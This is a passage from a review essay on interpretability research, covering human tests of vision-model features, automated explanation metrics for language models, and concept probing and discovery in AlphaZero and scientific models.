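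Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the test. They replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 by working out what the unit did not respond to. In the original test, people had scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. The original scores were therefore 23 points above the new ones for ResNet-50 and about 26 points above for ViT-B/32, which reverses the networks' order.

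The new test by Colin and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. After seeing examples, people had to click where a feature would be active in a new picture, or describe the feature in words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. On the clicking task, where 50 is chance, the median scores were:

| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled pictures | 86.0 |
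| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled pictures | 80.3 |
| CLIP | Pictures with text | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | Pictures with text | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 |

The last four are foundation models, which are trained on broad data for general use. All four scored below ViT-B, a network of similar size trained on labelled pictures. The result was the same for descriptions. This is evidence against a simple link between broad training and interpretability, but weaker evidence against the diversity hypothesis, because the models differ in both data and objective. Training on labels rewards a network for sorting pictures into categories that people have already named, which may matter more than the variety of the pictures. Consistent with this, models whose judgements of similarity matched people's broad categories tended to have clearer features, with a correlation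 of 0.84 on one data set.

Colin and colleagues tested too few models to support their conclusion that interpretability is largely independent of skill. Across their six models, the correlation between clicking scores and accuracy at naming pictures was −0.48, which was not statistically significant. But with six models, a correlation has to be stronger than roughly 0.8 in either direction to reach significance, so they could easily have missed a moderate trade-off.

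The best predictor of clear features was locality, how far a feature's activity concentrates in one part of the picture. For a picture with n pixels, the measure is

locality = (√n − sum / length) / (√n − 1)

where "sum" is the total activity and "length" is the square root of the sum of its squares. With four pixels, activity of (1, 0, 0, 0) gives (2 − 1) / 1 = 1, while an even spread of (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (2 − 4/2) / 1 = 0. The correlation with clicking scores was 0.91. DINOv3, whose objective encourages local features, also scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2. Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable link between concentrated activity and interpretability, but they examined single units, which often respond to several unrelated things.

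The two networks trained on labels allow a rare comparison of network size, and the larger one scored 5.7 points higher. Even here, the larger network's sparse autoencoder had twice as many directions (7,680 versus 3,840), which may explain some of the gain.

People were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, although that model had the lowest clicking score. People's sense that they understand a feature is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they do. The CoinRun ratings depended on whether features made sense to the researchers, who did not have to use the features to predict anything.

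### Tests with language models

Language models have too many features for people to examine one by one, so researchers often have another language model write an explanation for each feature. They commonly test an explanation by marking words in new passages and checking whether a model can use the explanation to tell which marked words activate the feature.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Scores rose with size for both trained models and versions with random weights, and at the largest size the two scored about the same. Heap and colleagues suspect that scores rose because larger models were given larger dictionaries, in which each direction covers less and is easier to describe. A rising score therefore doesn't prove that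 larger models have learned clearer concepts.

Features in the random versions tended to respond to only one or a few distinct tokens, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. A feature for the word "cheese" is very easy to explain, but a more abstract feature for cheese in any language may be harder to explain. A test of interpretability alone can therefore score features that are barely abstract above more abstract ones.

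Reviews of the field give no settled answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that features are sparser and more specific on average in larger models, as general concepts split into detailed ones. This may make each feature easier to describe but the whole collection harder to survey. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites one study in which models performed better when their neurons had less specific meanings, and another that found the opposite.

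The most positive result about scale comes from models designed to be interpretable. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) labelled over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts. They added a module, just before the output layer, that expresses each prediction as a sum of contributions from known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder. They trained the models to identify the labelled concepts as well as to predict text.

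As computing power increased a thousandfold, the models became better at identifying concepts, separated known from unknown ones more cleanly, and relied less on the remainder. The drop in performance did not grow with scale. But training directly encouraged much of what these measures capture, so the improvement may show only that larger models learn this extra task better, as they do most tasks. The models trained with more computing power were also both larger and used more text. The result shows that scale and interpretability are compatible, but not that ordinary training produces interpretable concepts as it scales up.

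### How an experiment could isolate variety

Some smaller experiments have changed the training data while keeping other factors fixed. *Facts in Stats* (2025) trained language models on artificial text and varied how many templates each fact appeared in. After training with high diversity, the researchers froze the network and retrained only its output layer on low-diversity text. The model still recalled facts perfectly, which suggests that its features represented facts separately from templates. After training with low diversity, retraining the output layer on diverse text helped very little, so the problem was in the features.

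*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) varied diversity and the number of examples separately in artificial data. Raising diversity from 0.1 to 0.6 on the paper's scale increased the accuracy of choosing the right features from 20% to 100%. Using ten times as many examples increased it from 70% to 100%. The sizes of these gains are hard to compare because the starting points differed, but the results show that diversity and the number of examples can have separate effects. Neither of these papers tested whether people could understand the features.

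Varied data may also make it easier to identify the circuit (part of a network) behind a behaviour, but harder to decide how to interpret that circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) changed how evenly the training examples covered the possible cases. More even coverage left fewer circuits that could account for the network's behaviour, but more possible interpretations of each one.

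A fuller test could use a game with eight versions, covering every combination of fixed or varied textures, object arrangements and rules of motion. Researchers would train networks of the same size on each version for the same number of steps, from several random starting points. Winning would have to depend on all three properties, because varying something that doesn't affect the task may have no effect on the network. The diversity hypothesis predicts clear low-level features when textures vary, clear object features when arrangements vary, and clear high-level features when rules vary. If varying any one property made features clearer at every level, diversity would matter, but the hypothesis would be wrong that each kind of variety affects only one level. Repeating the experiment with larger networks would show the effect of size.

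The effect of skill is harder to separate from that of variety, because networks trained on more varied levels are usually more skilled. One approach is to train a network on many varied levels, stop when it completes, say, 80% of unseen levels, and compare it with a network that was fully trained on fewer levels and also completes 80%. If the first network still had clearer features, that would be evidence that variety has an effect beyond improving skill, although the networks would also differ in how long they were trained. A second comparison could use networks trained for the same length of time, with weight decay to improve the skill of the one trained on fewer levels.

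Raters should predict where a network's features will be active in new scenes without knowing how the network was trained. The examples should cover moderate as well as extreme activity, as in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton's (2024) study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Using dictionaries of equal size and comparing the results with those from untrained networks would guard against the false gains that Heap and colleagues found. Removing a feature, as Hilton and colleagues did with the saws, would show whether the network uses the concept that people think they recognise.

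## What concepts a network forms when it becomes expert in one field

A network can gain experience through varied training or through depth, which means more training within a single field. On Olah's curve, a network that surpasses the best people in its field should have concepts that are clear but alien to them. Studies of human experts show one way depth can change a learner's concepts.

### How novices and experts sort physics problems

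In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook problems to eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course. Both groups sorted the problems by how they would solve them, without pencil and paper.

The novices sorted mostly by the objects in the problems. For example, they put a merry-go-round with a rotating disk because both were "rotational things". The experts grouped problems that looked different but depended on the same principle, such as the conservation of energy. Both groups averaged between eight and nine categories, but only five of the 20 distinct categories appeared in both. The experts took 45 seconds per problem and the novices took 30, so finding the principle may have required extra work.

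In a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the principles varied separately. One novice sorted them entirely by surface features, and put two problems under "conservation of energy" because they mentioned energy, although the solution depended on momentum. A physics professor's sorting matched the researchers' own for all but one problem. A fourth-year student sorted by principle but split the problems about forces according to their objects.

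A principle is an abstraction because it applies to both a spring and a sliding block. The novices' categories were also abstractions, since they grouped different objects, such as a merry-go-round and a disk, but they kept details that matter less for the solution. But the groups were small. The experts had also studied more areas of physics as well as more mechanics, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of deeper knowledge of mechanics. Mason and Singh repeated the exercise with three introductory classes in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses* and report findings that contrast with the original ones.

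### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, starts with random weights and learns chess only by playing against itself. Its network estimates the likely result of a game and gives a probability for each possible move. A search program uses these estimates to explore continuations, and training moves the estimates towards the results of the search and of the finished games.

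AlphaZero is useful for testing whether human data is the only reason networks share human concepts. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) points out that learning without human games removes the main confound. Some human influence remains because people invented the rules of chess and researchers choose which concepts to look for.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked in AlphaZero's network for concepts that a computer could calculate from a chess position. Some came from Stockfish 8, a chess program with handwritten rules for judging positions. Another 116 were more specific, such as whether a player has two bishops. For each concept, they fitted linear probes to every layer at many points during a million training steps. They used up to 100,000 positions from human games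 to fit each probe and 30,000 others to test it. They also fitted probes to the raw input, to the untrained network and to random targets, which showed how much of the probes' accuracy depended on the trained network.

Many concepts were hard to read from the network until about 32,000 training steps, then quickly became easier. By 64,000 steps, a probe on the tenth of the network's 20 main layers explained over 75% of the variance in Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position. Probe accuracy usually rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off.

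To see how such concepts relate to the network's own judgement, McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of the result from a few of them:

estimate ≈ tanh(w₁ × material + w₂ × mobility + w₃ × king safety + … + constant)

Material measures the pieces each side has, mobility is how freely they can move, and tanh maps the sum to the range from −1 to 1. The weights show how closely each concept tracks the network's evaluation. In the 2022 journal version, material and the amount of space a player controls were the first to gain measurable weights, at 2,000 steps. King safety, mobility and threats gained substantial weights only from about 32,000 steps. When the researchers used only piece counts, the weights after 128,000 steps approached the values taught to human beginners.

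Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author of the study, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results. He thought that the version trained for 16,000 steps misjudged material, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. This progression resembles a novice becoming an expert, because judging king safety requires understanding how pieces work together, which is harder than counting them. But AlphaZero kept using material alongside the later concepts.

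Concepts developed similarly in a second training run, but networks from separate runs did not always play alike. In one common opening, Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. In four runs, the network gave one of these replies probabilities of 5.5%, 92.8%, 88.9% and 7.7%. The game seems to have determined which basic concepts were useful, while chance early in training determined which of the two good replies the network preferred.

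McGrath and colleagues describe the rapid changes as a critical period, but they did not test whether later training could make up for a disruption at that stage.

### What the probes could not explain

Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, were difficult or impossible to read with a probe. Each probe could use only a few units, so it may have missed concepts spread across the board. Other concepts, such as Stockfish's measure of threats, were clear in early layers and faded in later ones. AlphaZero may have used the threat information in an intermediate step and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe could not read.

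The probes' largest errors also had a pattern. In 12 positions where a probe scored White's position much higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation does not need to account for such captures because its search automatically looks further ahead during an exchange of pieces. AlphaZero's search does not do this, so its network must account for some captures itself. The errors therefore stem partly from a difference between the two programs.

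The researchers also broke the activity in each layer into components without using human concepts, but they could not explain most of the components in the later layers. These components could be unfamiliar concepts, steps in choosing a move, or artifacts of the method. Finding new concepts requires a more targeted method.

### Deriving a concept from AlphaZero's choices

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues use such a method in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), later published in a journal as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task, and represent it as a direction in the network's activity.

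The method compares the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with a line that its search considered and rejected. If a plan aims to increase something, such as the activity of the pieces, the network's activity should lie further along the corresponding direction in the preferred line. The researchers look for the vector v that minimises

|v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

while meeting this condition at every step:

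v · activity in preferred line ≥ v · activity in rejected line

Minimising the sum favours a vector that uses few units. A vector of zeros would meet the condition as written, so a working version also needs a minimum difference between the two sides. Suppose this difference is 1 and a layer has two units:

| Step | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
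| 2 | (2, 4) | (3, 2) | (−1, 2) |

The first step requires 2v₂ to be at least 1, so v₂ must be at least 0.5. The vector (0, 0.5) meets both conditions and has the smallest possible sum. It gives the first unit zero weight, and that unit does not distinguish the lines consistently.

For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also compared the preferred line with rejected lines that branched off later, to narrow down the possible vectors. They skipped pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between the two could be arbitrary.

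To improve their chances of finding new concepts, the researchers searched positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, which rates chess strength, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the other. The researchers concentrated on two layers where positions from AlphaZero's games varied along more directions than positions from human games (8,269 versus 7,857 in one layer). This difference suggests that human play is missing something, but the extra directions need not be useful concepts.

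### Keeping concepts that are teachable and new

Many of the resulting vectors described only one position or duplicated known ideas, so Schut and colleagues first tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. For each concept, they collected positions where AlphaZero's preferred line fitted the vector. The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some positions and tested it on the rest.

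For comparison, the researchers trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students learned much more from positions chosen for a concept. After 50 passes through a small set of these positions, they reached a level that would have taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. But these students also improved more on random positions, so some of what they learned was not specific to the concept. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

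The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers found the main directions of activity in positions from human games, and separately in positions from AlphaZero's games. They then measured the error when each set was used to reconstruct the concept vector. The novelty score is the human set's error minus the AlphaZero set's. For example, if the vector is (3, 4), a human set containing only the first direction misses a part of length 4, and an AlphaZero set containing only the second misses a part of length 3, so the score is 1. A concept passed if the AlphaZero set had the smaller error for every number of directions tested.

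This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. The novelty test measures only what happens in human games, so it could count an idea as new even if players understand it but avoid it as too risky.

### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster studied a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

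| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The last score may contain a misprint. The journal version gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 percentage points, and the preprint gives a final score of 44%. Both figures fit a score of 7 out of 16. If that score is right, the four grandmasters together improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52.

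Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, which Schut and colleagues call statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Each gain is a whole number of puzzles, and 13 whole numbers with this average and this mix of rises, ties and falls must have a standard error of at least about 0.3, which puts the average less than three standard errors above zero. This is still evidence of real improvement, but much weaker evidence than a standard error of 0.12 would provide.

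The paper describes no control group for the grandmasters, although the networks had a comparison with random positions. The grandmasters may have improved because they had learned to expect surprising moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, or because some of the later puzzles were easier. A second group of grandmasters could study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then solve the same final puzzles. If the first group still did better, the concepts would be a more likely cause.

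The method also finds only concepts that lie along a single direction and use relatively few units, and it explains each plan with one concept. The researchers call the human study a proof of concept. The study gives reasonable evidence that a few experts can learn to find more of AlphaZero's moves by studying examples, and weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts the vectors encode.

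### New concepts or familiar ones with different weights

The puzzles suggest how AlphaZero's ideas differ from human ones. In one, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in front of the king. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so several moves later White could give up a queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position.

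Each part of this plan is familiar to players, who know how to provoke weaknesses and sometimes sacrifice a queen. The combination seemed new, as did how much AlphaZero gave up for a long-term advantage. On the usual scale, a queen is worth 9 points and a knight and a bishop are worth 6 together, so the exchange loses 3 points.

Suppose the sacrifice also gives White's other pieces 4 units of extra activity. A player who values each unit at half a point calculates −3 + 2 = −1 and rejects the sacrifice. A player who values it at a full point calculates −3 + 4 = 1 and accepts. The two players have the same concepts but weigh them differently. Schut and colleagues suggest that people develop prior biases about which concepts matter in a position, while AlphaZero places less emphasis on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

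Complexity could also explain some of the difference. AlphaZero learned these concepts late, and the grandmasters found the positions very complicated. But late learning is only indirect evidence of complexity, because a network may also learn a simple feature late if it is rare. The grandmasters improved after seeing only four examples per concept, which suggests that they already had many of the parts needed to understand them.

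Reconstructing each discovered vector from the vectors of known concepts is one way to separate these explanations. An almost complete reconstruction would favour different weights on known concepts, while a large remainder that still helped to predict good moves would favour a new concept. As a step towards this, Schut and colleagues made a graph linking discovered concepts to known ones. It linked the concept in this puzzle to controlling space and recapturing pieces, but it does not show how much of the concept these known ones explain.

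The results partially support the natural abstraction hypothesis. AlphaZero developed several concepts that human chess players also use, without seeing their games. But sharing these concepts still allowed for different judgements about which ones matter.

### Known and unknown concepts in scientific models

Specialised scientific models provide another test, because they learn from measurements of nature. Protein language models, for example, train on the amino acid sequences of proteins. The review *From conservation scores to language models* reports that up to 63% of the strongest attention weights in such models linked amino acids that were close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% by chance. This suggests that the models recovered part of a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. The review also notes that the match does not prove that the models use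 this structure to make predictions.

A feature that resembles a known concept may also match it only some of the time. Researchers had identified a feature in the DNA model Evo 2 that seemed to detect prophages, which are viral sequences inserted into the DNA of bacteria. *LAMBDA* (2026) tested the feature on a wider set of genomes and found that it was active in the right places in some but gave noisy or misplaced signals in others. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activity scored 0.680.

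Other features have no established name. For example, *CADENCE* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder on a model trained on recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and found recurring parts of the waveform that are smaller than the patterns used in diagnosis. These could be new medical concepts or just convenient fragments for reconstructing the signal, so the lack of a name is weak evidence that a feature is new and useful. It would be much better evidence if the feature predicted something about patients that known measurements could not.

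*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to make such labels testable. A language model proposes a biological label for a feature, and the label implies a prediction that an experiment could refute. The paper also distinguishes how interpretable a feature is from how well the language model describes it. A poor description may reflect the language model's limits, especially in a field where people have not yet named many patterns.

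The most practical example comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Goodfire examined Pleiades, a model of DNA and the chemical marks on it, to find out how the model detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. Pleiades covers a narrow subject but is large. It has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens, according to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet.

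Goodfire found that the model's decisions depended mostly on the lengths of the fragments. A simple classifier that used only these lengths ranked a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person 78% of the time. The company reports in *Life Sciences* that a simplified classifier based on the finding also worked on an independent group of people. The finding is therefore less likely to be an accident of the first data set, although a difference in how clinics handle patients' samples could still affect both groups.

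The discovery was that fragment length, an existing concept that researchers can measure directly, is relevant to Alzheimer's disease. As in chess, a specialised network seems to have given a familiar concept more weight than people did.

### What narrow training costs

A network that becomes expert in one field can also come to depend on the conditions in which it learned. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays standard chess at grandmaster level, with a rating of about 2,750. Its rating is close to an amateur's in Chess960, a variant with the same pieces and almost the same rules, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order.

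Strong human players also have to adjust to Chess960, because the openings they have memorised no longer help. But principles such as controlling the centre still apply. To see whether the network represented these principles the same way in Chess960 as in standard chess, the researchers asked experts to label 240 Chess960 positions with six concepts. The researchers fitted probes on standard positions and tested them on both kinds of chess.

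Accuracy fell for every concept. With the best type of probe, it dropped from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts, which are squares where a knight is safe from enemy pawns, and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre. Lomasov and colleagues describe the overall drop as 10% to 20%, but for this type of probe it ranges from about 4 to 11 percentage points. Chance accuracy is 50%, so much of the information carried over. The network had not simply memorised familiar positions, although its concepts were partly tied to them.

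Human concepts were also harder to read in later layers, with accuracy typically falling from 70% to 85% in the early layers to 50% to 65% in the fifteenth of 18. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the representations behind strong play diverge from human thinking. A simpler explanation is that the later layers keep mainly the information needed to choose a move. AlphaZero's concepts more often levelled off than faded, so expertise does not inevitably cause the decline.

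The fall in playing strength is the clearest evidence that narrow training has a drawback. The probes can't show whether broader training would avoid it, because Lomasov and colleagues retrained only the probes, not the chess network, when they combined standard and Chess960 positions. A network trained on both games might form concepts that transfer better, but with the same amount of training it might also play standard chess worse.
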